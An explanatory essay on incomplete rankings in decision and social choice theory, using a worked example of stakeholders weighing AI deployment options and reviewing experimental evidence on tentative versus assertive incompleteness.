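# Incomplete rankings of AI deployment policies: what a group should do when stakeholders say that outcomes cannot be ranked

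## What does it mean to say that two AI deployment outcomes cannot be ranked?

A ranking of options is incomplete when, for some pair, neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good. Decision theorists, who study how a person should choose, have written about incomplete rankings since at least the 1950s. Incomplete rankings also matter in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn many people's judgements into one decision.

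A deployment policy is a decision about whether a developer makes an AI system available, to whom and under what conditions. The group making this decision, such as a company's board or a regulator, may consult stakeholders, meaning people or organisations whom the policy affects and whose judgement the group wants. Some stakeholders will say which of the likely outcomes is better, while others will say that the outcomes cannot be ranked.

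A stakeholder who says that two outcomes cannot be ranked may mean that they are equally good, that she has not yet decided how they compare, that she has concluded that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal, or that one of them is unacceptable. A group that confuses these meanings may choose at random when it should have waited for evidence, or count an objection as an abstention.

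### The relation "at least as good as"

One relation is enough to keep the meanings apart. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". The other comparisons follow from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. In plain words, x is better.
- Indifference, x ~ y: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. This is a tie.
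- If neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, x and y are an unranked pair.

A ranking is complete when x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both) holds for every two options. It is transitive when x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A ranking can have one property without the other, and the rankings that matter most for what follows are transitive but incomplete. Mathematicians call a transitive ranking a preorder if it also counts each option as at least as good as itself. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) remarks that essentially all the classical work in social choice theory assumes complete preferences.

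### Four options and three stakeholders

Suppose a developer has four options for a new model: release it generally (G), release it generally and set up a safeguard fund (G+), limit it to vetted users (L), or hold it back (H). Each option's score is its benefit minus w times its harm, where w is the number of units of benefit needed to make up for one unit of harm.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Score at w = 0.8 | w = 1.0 | w = 1.2 | w = 1.35 | w = 1.4 | w = 1.5 |
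|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| G+ | 10.5 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| L | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.65 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three stakeholders accepts a range of values for the weight w: Ana from 0.8 to 1.5, Ben from 1.0 to 1.4, and Cleo from 1.35 to 1.5. They each rank a pair of outcomes only if every weight in their range gives the same ranking. Analysts who help people choose between options by several criteria follow the same rule. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) describes methods that start from a class of candidate models of a person's preferences and treat one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when every model that fits the person's statements ranks it at least as high.

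G beats L when 10 − 6w is greater than 4 − w, that is, when w is below 1.2. G+ beats L when w is below 1.3. Ana's range and Ben's range each contain weights on both sides of both thresholds, so neither of them can rank L against G or G+. Cleo's weights are all above 1.3, so she prefers L to both forms of general release.

The three agree on everything else. G+ beats G at any weight because it brings half a unit more benefit for the same harm. H comes last for all of them, since even G scores above zero until w passes about 1.67. For Ana and Ben, no option is best, but G+ and L are both maximal, meaning that no available option is strictly preferred to either.

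H is the only option without any harm. L causes some harm, so it is not better than H in every respect, yet all three stakeholders rank L above H. A trade-off between different goods is therefore not enough to make a pair unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this point about software that lists the Pareto-optimal options, those that nobody can improve on one objective without a loss on another. Three apples and four oranges may be Pareto-optimal alongside one apple and seven oranges, and the list will look the same whether the consumer is indifferent between the bundles or unable to rank them. Only the consumer's preferences determine which is the case.

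### Telling an unranked pair from a tie

Ana reports that neither G nor L is better, but she would report the same if they were equally good. The small-improvement test can distinguish a tie from a case where the options cannot be ranked. It involves improving one option slightly and checking whether it is now better than the other. If G and L were equally good, anything better than G would also be better than L. G+ is better than G, but Ana does not rank it above L, because L still scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5, at a weight of 1.5. So she did not consider G and L equally good.

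By contrast, someone whose only weight is 1.2 gives G and L the same score, 2.8, so the two are truly tied. The safeguard fund breaks the tie by raising the score of general release to 3.3.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Both applied it to preferences, and philosophers later applied it to value. In Joseph Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

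The test relies on one part of transitivity: if x is better than y, and y ties with z, then x is better than z. People's judgements do not always obey this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Suppose a drinker who likes plain coffee tries each cup in turn until one tastes sweeter than the plain cup. She prefers the plain cup to this one but not to the cup just before it, although she cannot tell the two sweetened cups apart. Her answers fit the pattern used to identify an unranked pair, but only because she cannot taste such small differences. G and L differ by six units of benefit and five of harm, so nobody is likely to mistake one for the other. A group that asked about two nearly identical safeguards would have more reason to worry about this error.

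Even where transitivity holds, a positive result shows only that the two outcomes are not tied. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the test cannot tell a pair that has no order from one whose order is indeterminate because "better" is vague. Philosophers disagree about whether incomparable pairs have no order or an indeterminate one.

An unranked pair can become ranked if one option improves or worsens enough. If general release kept its harm of 6 and its benefit rose above 11.5, it would be better than L at every weight that Ana accepts. If its benefit fell below 8, L would be better at all of those weights. Between 8 and 11.5, Ana does not rank the two. Ben's unranked range is 9 to 11. Even Cleo has one, from 10.75 to 11.5, but none of the four options falls within it.

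A person can have no preference between two outcomes without valuing them equally. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal value, anchovy would have the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni, so pepperoni could not be better than mushroom. Similarly, Ana has no preference between L and either G or G+. Any single set of scores that gives L the same value as both would make G and G+ equal, contradicting her judgement that the safeguard fund is an improvement.

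Another objection is that completeness is unavoidable because people eventually have to make choices. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports this as a common defence but does not accept it, since a comparison may fail for reasons as ordinary as indistinct options or a lack of time. Ana would tick a box if the form gave her only two, but her tick might not express a ranking. Cailloux and Destercke count an answer as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context, and they describe an experiment in which answers changed with the form of the question. Researchers described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead gave the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive,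 and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Because the two groups were different people, the result does not prove that any one person had an unranked pair, but it does show how much a forced answer can depend on the way the question is asked.

### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

Ana and Ben have given the group the same ranking, with the same gaps, but they explain the gaps differently. Ben expects evidence to narrow his range. Ana says that she has thought about how to weigh this harm against this benefit, and that her range of 0.8 to 1.5 is final.

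The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen named the two positions in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). Incompleteness is tentative when a pair is not yet ranked but may be after more deliberation or information. It is assertive when a person affirms that the pair cannot be ranked, and so expects no further inquiry to rank it. The paper does not develop the distinction, as its main concern is how to choose when no option is best.

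Sen (2016) discusses this at greater length two decades later, in *Reason and Justice*. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop only one of two attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf reasons as far as he can and concludes that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other options, and would give up Nineveh to save the whole of Syria. Sen claims that Ashraf's reasoning is complete because it answers both questions. It is false that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand people, and the reverse is also false. Anyone who insists that one of the two statements must be true needs a reason other than the convenience of having a ranking.

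Sen illustrates tentative incompleteness with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two haystacks. In the usual telling, the haystacks are equally attractive, so they are tied. Sen prefers to think that one was probably larger and that the donkey could not work out which. The haystacks are then unranked only for the time being, because they have an order that the donkey had not yet found.

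Economists have often seen gaps in a ranking as a shortcoming. *Graph Aggregation* treats incomplete preferences as a form of bounded rationality, and Wang objects to that label because it hints at a flaw or a lack of information. The label suits Ben, who lacks information and says so, but applying it to Ana would require showing that she has overlooked something. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) note in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* that some prevailing economic models assume incompleteness is temporary, so that people who keep their options open reveal a taste for flexibility. That describes Ben, who has a reason to wait, but it gives Ana no reason to do so.

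Calling the gaps in Ben's ranking "tentative" does not guarantee that evidence will fill them. If the evidence narrows his range to 1.0–1.15, he will put both forms of general release above L. If it narrows the range to 1.32–1.4, he will put L above both. At 1.22–1.28 he will prefer G+ to L and L to G. Each result is a completion of his present ranking, meaning a complete ranking that keeps every judgement he has already made and fills the gaps. But his range could also narrow to 1.1–1.35, which would leave his ranking unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that can be resolved in exactly one way, because a complete ranking already exists but has not been discovered, from incompleteness that can be resolved in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Ben's could be either kind, and Sen's word "tentative" covers both.

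Missing information complicates Ana's side as well. Sen allows that some gaps in knowledge cannot be closed in practice, especially when the consequences lie in the future. A stakeholder could therefore expect, as Ana does, that no ranking will ever emerge, and still believe that one of the outcomes is in fact better. She would not be affirming that the pair is non-rankable. Sen returned to the subject in *The importance of incompleteness* (2018), where he asks how incompleteness arises in rational reflection and how theories of justice should make room for it.

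### Where a missing group ranking comes from

The gaps so far have been in individuals' rankings. A group may lack a ranking of two options because a stakeholder has considered them and cannot compare them, but it may also lack one because its members disagree. For example, Cleo and a stakeholder whose weights run from 0.8 to 1.0 both have complete rankings of the four options, but they rank G and L in opposite orders. If a group made up of these two declares the pair unranked, it does so even though neither member finds the options hard to compare. A group may also lack a ranking because it is missing answers, for instance because Ben has not returned the form or the form never mentioned G+.

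Computer scientists who study voting distinguish these cases. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues separate a ranking that is incomplete because the questioning is still under way from one that contains real incomparability, as may happen when several criteria matter. They look for outcomes that could still turn out to be the most preferred, and for outcomes that will be the most preferred whatever the missing answers are. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* calls this kind of approach reasonable when people have complete preferences that nobody has fully collected, but studies preferences that themselves have gaps.

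Two small cases in Cailloux and Destercke show the difference. Each option has a mark on each of three criteria. An analyst knows only that a client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that criteria on which two options have equal marks don't affect how they compare. The analyst can infer that the client prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but cannot tell how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2), although she may know herself.

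In the other case, no information is missing, so asking more questions would not produce a ranking. A fixed rule counts one option as at least as good as another if it does as well or better on at least two of the three criteria and does not fall short by 2 or more on any of them. Under this rule, if two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), neither is at least as good as the other. The first does better on only one criterion, and the second does better on two but falls short by 2 on the third.

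A finished ranking may not show why it has gaps. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* represents a person who judges by several criteria as the overlap of several complete rankings, one for each criterion, so she ranks a pair only where they all agree. A committee that ranks only where it is unanimous works in the same way. If one member has a weight of exactly 0.8 and the other of exactly 1.5, their joint ranking of the four options is the same as Ana's, with the same gaps. The committee's members might reach agreement through discussion, but Ana can't close her gaps that way because she has no one to persuade. A group that wants to respond sensibly has to record the reason for each gap when it collects the rankings, because it cannot recover the reason afterwards.

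In the example, the ranking has a gap between G and L only because Ana and Ben do not rank the pair. Cleo prefers L, and nobody prefers G.

### A prohibition is a ranking

People who say "You cannot weigh that against money" are often ranking outcomes very firmly, although they sound as if they are refusing to rank them. Suppose a stakeholder thinks general release is out of the question. She ranks G and G+ below both L and H, and would do so even if the benefit were 10,000 instead of 10. She therefore ranks the pairs that Ana leaves unranked.

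The formal version is a lexicographic preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains that such a preference gives one good absolute priority over another, so the lesser good counts only when two options are tied on the greater. A stakeholder who looks at harm first and uses benefit to break ties ranks every outcome in the example, in the order H, L, G+, G. No fixed weight w reproduces her preference across all possible benefits, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the harm. Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over bundles of two goods. So a stakeholder's judgements can be complete even if they do not fit a scoring formula.

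Some philosophers have nonetheless classed absolute priority as a kind of incommensurability. James Griffin included what he called trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. Joseph Raz described a case that looks like trumping but, he argued, is different. Someone offers a person a large sum to leave his spouse for a month, and the offer causes indignation. Raz holds that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He does not infer that companionship is worth more than money, because then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, people who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they are.

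A stakeholder who ranks general release last and one who does not rank it can therefore give a group the same refusal. Their responses to a large improvement will sometimes distinguish them. Ana would prefer general release to L if its benefit reached 12, while the stakeholder with the prohibition would not prefer it at any figure. But someone who thinks about a deployment as Raz thinks about marriage might also refuse at every figure, without believing that general release is worse. The group has to ask her directly whether it is worse. If she says yes, she has ranked the pair, and the group should count her as opposed.

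## How can incompleteness that deliberation may resolve be told from incompleteness that is asserted?

Asking stakeholders directly whether general release is worse identifies those who mean a prohibition. Some of the others will answer that G is neither better nor worse than L, nor equal to it. The group then has to decide whether to keep inquiring. It will pay for studies that cannot change Ana's answer if it treats that answer as unsettled, and it may stop asking Ben shortly before he would have reached a ranking if it treats his answer as final.

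What further inquiry can achieve depends on why the pair is unranked. Philosophers have offered at least five explanations, which lead to different advice.

### Why a pair may be unranked

The simplest explanation is that a ranking exists and the person does not know it. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, call this provisional incompleteness and take an example from Sen. Medical treatment and a trip abroad are very different goods, yet someone who knows enough about her own health may have little trouble ranking them. Ben thinks he is in this position. He does not know how long the harm from general release would last for the people who suffer it, and he expects that finding out would show him how heavily to weigh it. He only needs to know where the weight lies relative to the thresholds of 1.2 and 1.3, not its exact value. Sen made the general point that a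 ranking usually becomes complete well before the range of weights narrows to a single value.

Some of the missing knowledge may come only from experience. Bellanca and Biggeri mention a diner who wants to rank the dishes on a menu by taste and must first eat them. Similarly, a stakeholder may have to live with a harm during a trial, rather than read about it in a briefing paper, to learn how much it matters to her.

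John Broome has defended a different explanation, that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Suppose every weight in Ana's range is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. At each weight, G beats L, L beats G, or they tie. On a standard treatment of vagueness, it is then true that one of the two is at least as good as the other, because this holds however the word is made precise. But nothing settles which one it is. Ana instead asserts that neither is at least as good as the other. Someone who thinks the comparison is vague therefore does not hold Sen's assertive position, but she is not waiting for information either. Her ranking becomes complete only if somebody chooses a precise meaning for "better", as a legislature does for "adult" when it sets the age of adulthood at eighteen.

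Joseph Raz's view supports Ana. He holds that if two options are incommensurable, it is false that either is better and false that they are equal, so there is no hidden ranking to uncover. Reason permits either option, and the person chooses. In cases like his example of marriage and money, a group that kept returning with improved offers would insult the stakeholder and waste its own time.

Ruth Chang agrees that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She argues that options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". In the terms used here, two options on a par are still an unranked pair, since neither is at least as good as the other. Chang adds that a person facing such a pair can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. This adds a third possibility to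 Sen's two, in which the pair becomes ranked because the person has made a ranking rather than discovered one.

Bellanca and Biggeri reach a similar view by considering dilemmas, such as that of a mother who can afford music lessons for only one of her equally talented twins. Tossing a coin would seem unjust and senseless to her, so she looks for reasons she can stand by, and through this deliberation she comes to give one child priority over the other.

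Suppose that Ana, after a long discussion, commits to giving harm and benefit equal weight (w = 1.0) and so ranks the options G+, G, L, H. Ben might arrive at the same ranking because a study had narrowed his range. The group's records would show the same change in both cases. But Ana could have committed to a weight of 1.4 on the same facts and put L first, so her new ranking does not prove that her earlier assertion was wrong.

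Isaac Levi attributed hard choices to value conflicts that a person has not resolved. According to *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), Levi's decision maker treats several ways of scoring the options, and every mixture of them, as permissible. She may choose any option that ranks first under at least one of these. Ana's range has this form, since every weight between 0.8 and 1.5 is a mixture of the two ends. But Levi wrote of "unresolved" conflict, which leaves room for the person to reconsider and discard some of the weights.

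Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, use Sen's terms to call incompleteness tentative when it comes from limited information and assertive when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value. But Sen's definition of tentative incompleteness mentions deliberation as well as information, so the cause alone doesn't determine the kind. A person torn between two values today may expect to settle the matter by thinking, while another may lack a fact that nobody will ever be able to find out. A group therefore needs to ask both what causes a gap and whether it is likely to be closed.

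| Explanation | Is there a ranking to discover? | Would more facts help? | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | Yes, if anyone can obtain them | Finding the ranking |
| Vagueness | No definite one | No | Drawing a line |
| Incommensurability | No | No | Nothing; the person chooses without a ranking |
| Parity | No | No | Commitment to one option |
| Unresolved conflict | Perhaps | Sometimes | More thought about the values |

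### Tests that a group could run

The small-improvement test cannot distinguish between these five explanations, because all of them allow the same result. For example, if Buridan's donkey cannot work out which haystack is larger, it will probably still not know after someone adds a handful of hay to one of them. The group therefore needs other tests.

A group that uses the small-improvement test needs to put the original option and the improved one to the same person. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) shows that when some people leave pairs of options unranked, improving an option can make a population choose it less often. If one panel voted on G and another on G+, and G+ did worse, the group could not conclude that people disliked the safeguard fund.

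**Supplying the missing facts** is the obvious test for ignorance, but the group must first fix the outcomes it is asking about. Suppose a pilot shows that general release would bring 12 units of benefit instead of 10. Ana will now prefer it to L, as she said she would. She has not changed her mind about the original pair, because the pilot has replaced one of the outcomes in it. To test her assertion, the facts must bear on how she weighs 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm against 4 and 1, for example by telling her more about what the harm is like.

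Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, ran the test in reverse by withholding facts. They asked 200 people to compare gambles with symbols in place of some payments. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and the same unknown sum in the other, 93% called them equal and 3% said they did not know how to rank them. When the two unknown sums could differ, 36% said they did not know. So people can tell whether a missing fact matters, and a group can reasonably expect gaps of this sort to close once people learn the sums.

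If a stakeholder still does not rank the pair after receiving the facts, she may be right that it cannot be ranked, or she may have received the wrong facts. If she does rank it, the group should ask what convinced her, since she may have made a commitment that had little to do with those facts.

**Allowing time.** Time can help even without new facts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that participants who had to choose every time came to know their own preferences better during a session, although they learned nothing new about the products. A stakeholder whose values conflict might do the same over several weeks. But she might also give way to colleagues or tire of the question, so a late ranking does not always result from deliberation.

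**Asking again.** People often choose differently when they face the same risky choice twice (Dohmen and Gerasimou 2025), and researchers have often taken this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. Repeating a choice is an easy test to run, but it does little to show which of Sen's two kinds a gap belongs to. Suppose stakeholders must pick G or L, and each time use a weight drawn uniformly at random from their range. Ana would pick G with probability 4/7 and L with probability 3/7, so her two answers would differ 49% of the time. Ben's would differ 50% of the time. Cleo would pick L both times. Repetition would help to separate Cleo from the other two, but not Ana from Ben.

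A group that can ask only once could vary something irrelevant instead. Beresteanu and Rigotti study two 2018 elections to the Ohio Supreme Court in which the order of names on the ballot changed from precinct to precinct and the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. The order should not affect whom voters prefer, so if it changes the candidates' vote shares, some voters must have had no complete ranking. Beresteanu and Rigotti find that the order had a small but noticeable effect on their estimates. A company could list G first on half of its forms and L first on the other half. A difference in the answers would suggest that some respondents had no firm ranking, but it would not identify them, and carelessness could also produce it.

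**Asking what would change the person's mind** comes closest of the five tests to separating the two kinds of incompleteness. Ben can say in advance that if most victims recover within a month, he will lower his weight and rank G above L. Ana can say which changes to the outcomes would lead her to rank them, but she cannot name anything that would lead her to rank these two as they stand. The group should write down both answers before it collects evidence. If it then finds that most victims do recover within a month and Ben still has no ranking, his incompleteness was less tentative than he thought.

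The question cannot reveal considerations that people have never thought of. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) studied protected values, which are values that people say they would not trade for anything else. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, they found that people endorsed fewer of these absolute statements after trying to think of counterexamples, and were more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. Many protected values are firm rankings of the kind the previous section described, so the result is not direct evidence about unranked pairs. But a person who says "no benefit could justify this" and one who says "no inquiry could rank these" are both making claims about cases they have not examined.

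For this reason Ana may be sincere but mistaken. An argument she hasn't considered might show her that she had been counting the same harm twice. She could also have misjudged her own preferences, or be describing a habit of hesitation as a conclusion about value. The group can look for such errors by asking for her reasons and letting her answer the best case for ranking the pair each way. If she still holds her judgement after that, the group has better grounds for accepting it, though not proof. Demanding proof would be unfair, since someone who judges that G is better than L doesn't have to prove that no future argument will overturn that judgement.

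### What laboratory studies have found

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains why experimenters find unranked pairs hard to detect. If a person's preferences are complete, her choices reveal them straightforwardly. If they may be incomplete, picking option L over option G shows only that she does not strictly prefer G. Researchers have therefore given participants alternatives to choosing, such as postponing the decision, leaving it to chance or saying that they do not know.

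As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the experiment in *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006), participants compared a lottery with a sum of cash. They could commit to one immediately and receive a small bonus on the prize, or choose a week later without the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted the pair as unranked if a participant preferred waiting both to the lottery with a bonus and to the cash with a bonus. They conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete.

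This design is good at finding people like Ben, who have reason to give up money for another week because they expect to know more by then, or at least to have thought more. Ana would expect to be in the same position a week later, so she would have no reason to pay, and the experiment could miss her. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make a related objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, that the interpretation assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish for flexibility.

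Their own experiment replaced postponement with a coin toss. Participants chose 21 times between two urns of red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their colour. The first urn's contents were known and changed by five balls at each step, from all red to all black. The second urn always held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to chance.

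Someone with a single estimate of the unknown urn should be indifferent at no more than one step. Yet 48% of participants chose the coin toss at two or more steps, and over a third chose it at three or more. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a certain payment of €7.50, only 10% chose the coin toss more than once, so simple mistakes are an unlikely explanation. In a third version, they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. About 60% chose the coin toss repeatedly, and they tended to do so when the known urn offered a better chance of winning, as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

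The samples were small. The first experiment had 55 participants, and Cettolin and Riedl analysed only the 35 who had made no plainly inferior choices at either end of the list, although they report similar results for the full sample. Some people may also have shown the puzzling pattern because they like leaving things to chance. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), tested for this. About half of the people with the pattern behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, around a third showed a taste for randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. If these proportions hold generally, about a quarter of participants in the first experiment gave clear signs of unranked pairs.

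The gaps in the first experiment came only from ignorance of a fact about the second urn, which opening the urn would have revealed. Both urns paid either €15 or nothing, so anyone who wanted the money should have preferred the urn with the better chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. A group can therefore learn little from this result about people who know the facts and still decline to rank.

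Nielsen and Rigotti come closer to that case. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings and then choose between two new gambles for them. The algorithm would ignore any pair for which they had answered "I don't know".

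Of the participants, 39% gave this answer at least once, but they did so for an average of only 3.3 pairs out of 50, and it accounted for only 2–3% of all comparisons. They also used it differently from "the same". The gambles they did not know how to rank differed more in their payments than those they called equal. When Nielsen and Rigotti paired a gamble with itself, 93% called the two equal and fewer than 1% said that they did not know. So these participants were not failing to notice a small difference, like the drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar.

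Nielsen and Rigotti then tested whether facts would remove the gaps. Two new groups of about 150 people each made the same comparisons, but knew that the chance of a verb was exactly one third or one half. Only 11% of them were unsure of the probability, compared with 47% of the earlier participants, but 37% still had at least one pair they did not know how to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from people's tastes, especially their attitude to risk, and that efforts to inform them would be wasted.

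That conclusion may be too strong for a group of stakeholders. The missing fact was a single probability, and other information could still help someone decide how much risk to take. An uncertain taste may also become certain. The participants had said "I don't know", which is closer to Ben's position than to Ana's. When Nielsen and Rigotti later asked those who gave this answer why they had done so, 75% said that they had not known which gamble they preferred, and 17% said that they had not known how to compare them. The form did not let them answer that, in their final view, neither gamble ranked above the other.

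The same people also answered a version of the questionnaire without the options "the same" and "I don't know", some before the full version and some after. In 14% of cases where they reported a strict preference in the full version, they chose the other gamble in the shorter one. Of the participants, 95% had at least one such reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have unranked pairs that they are unaware of, but allow that random variation or learning may explain some of the reversals. Either way, a stakeholder can be wrong about whether she has a ranking, even when she reports one.

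Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods instead of gambles. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw 26 menus of two to five headsets, similar in price but different in features. Some had to choose from every menu. The others could select "I'm not choosing now", knowing that they might have to make a final choice later and pay a small fee for the delay. Of the 282 people in the analysis, 154 could defer. About a third of them did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half the menus.

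The study ran twice, and comparing the two versions comes close to testing Sen's distinction. In the first, participants could try on the headsets before their final choice, so deferring let them learn more. In the second, they learned nothing more. Participants deferred on an average of 3.8 menus in the first version and 4.8 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had deferred only because they hoped to learn more, they should have stopped deferring in the second version.

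This suggests that many people defer for reasons other than wanting facts, but it does not show that they thought the headsets could not be ranked. The fee for deferring was £1 in the first version and 50p in the second, so deferring cost less in the version where it brought less. The two versions were also run more than four years apart. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people from the first version because they had deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. People who deferred scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, with statements such as "I delay deciding", so some may have been putting off an unpleasant task. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

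None of these studies separates tentative from assertive incompleteness. To do so, researchers would have to ask people whether they expected to rank the pair later, give some of them new information and others only time, and then ask again to see whose predictions were right. They would also have to find out whether people with a new ranking had discovered something or had just made up their minds. A company consulting stakeholders over several months could collect much of this evidence.

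### What discussion changes

Deliberative polls provide larger-scale evidence on a slightly different question, whether discussion gives opinion a more orderly structure. In such a poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups with experts on hand and then answers the questionnaire again. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used these polls to study the question in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013).

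They looked for single-peaked rankings, where the options can be placed along a line, such as from most to least permissive, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common line, and found that discussion tended to increase that share, especially on issues the public had thought little about.

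That share can rise without anyone resolving an unranked pair. Suppose one person ranks three options G+, L, H, from best to worst, another ranks them H, L, G+, and a third ranks them G+, H, L. No line fits all three people, because each option is somebody's last choice, and a person with a single peak on a line of three options never ranks the middle one last. If discussion persuades the third person to move L above H, all three fit a line with L in the middle. The share rises from two thirds to one, although every ranking was complete before and after. To learn whether discussion resolves unranked pairs, pollsters would have to let people report such pairs before and after the discussion and ask for their reasons.

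### Wanting to keep the choice, or to be rid of it

A person's attitude to having a choice at all may offer another clue. In the model of Arlegi and colleagues, the two kinds of incompleteness have opposite effects on it. Write {G, L} for a decision that keeps both options open until a later date, and {G} or {L} for a decision that settles on one of them now. The model then predicts:

- Ben, whose gap is tentative, prefers {G, L} to both {G} and {L}. He expects to have a ranking by the later date and wants to be able to act on it.
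- Ana, whose gap is assertive, prefers {G} to {G, L}, and also prefers {L} to {G, L}. She does not expect the delay to help, and she finds it a burden to choose between options that she cannot rank.
- Cleo, who ranks L above G, finds {G, L} exactly as good as {L} and better than {G}, because she would choose L anyway.

Arlegi and colleagues illustrate the burden with William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will live. She would have preferred not to have the choice, and more time would not have made it easier.

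They also distinguish two forms of the aversion. Suppose Ana already faces {G+, L} and the company adds G. She will never choose G, since G+ is better, but she cannot rank G against L. Adding G makes things worse for her if she dislikes every unranked pair, but makes no difference if she dislikes only unranked pairs of options she might choose.

Based on the model, a group could ask its stakeholders whether they would rather keep both options open until the next meeting or drop one now. Wanting to keep both would suggest tentative incompleteness, while wanting to drop either one, no matter which, would suggest assertive incompleteness. But Arlegi and colleagues derive these attitudes from axioms and do not test them on people. They also assume that having more options is never valuable in itself. Ana might be comfortable with an unranked pair, or want to keep both options open so that the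 people affected could choose between them. Ben might dislike the suspense enough to want the matter settled before his evidence arrives.

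## What is lost when stakeholders are made to rank everything?

Ana can report a pair as unranked only if the form lets her. Researchers who study how people would like an automated system to behave usually don't allow this. They show a person many pairs of options and make her pick one from each pair. An analyst then looks for a score for each option that would explain her answers. Researchers have used versions of this method to learn people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, how to share out donated food, and which of two chatbot answers is better.

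### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most familiar formula for finding the scores in 1952. If V(x) and V(y) are the scores of two options, the probability that the person picks x is:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(x) − V(y))))

The number β measures how closely her choices follow the scores. When β is 1 and two options have equal scores, she picks each half the time. If one option leads by one point, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, she picks it 95% of the time. The analyst chooses the scores that make her actual answers most likely.

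*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for any number of options as the most common model of imperfect human choice in machine learning. It allows for mistakes, since a person with a β of zero picks at random and one with a very high β almost always picks the option with the highest score. But any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so the preferences they represent are always complete, with no unranked pairs.

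A single answer can also have several explanations. Wang imagines choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. He may prefer Lisbon, he may have been unable to rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or he may have formed a preference only while thinking it over. The analyst would record the same choice in all three cases.

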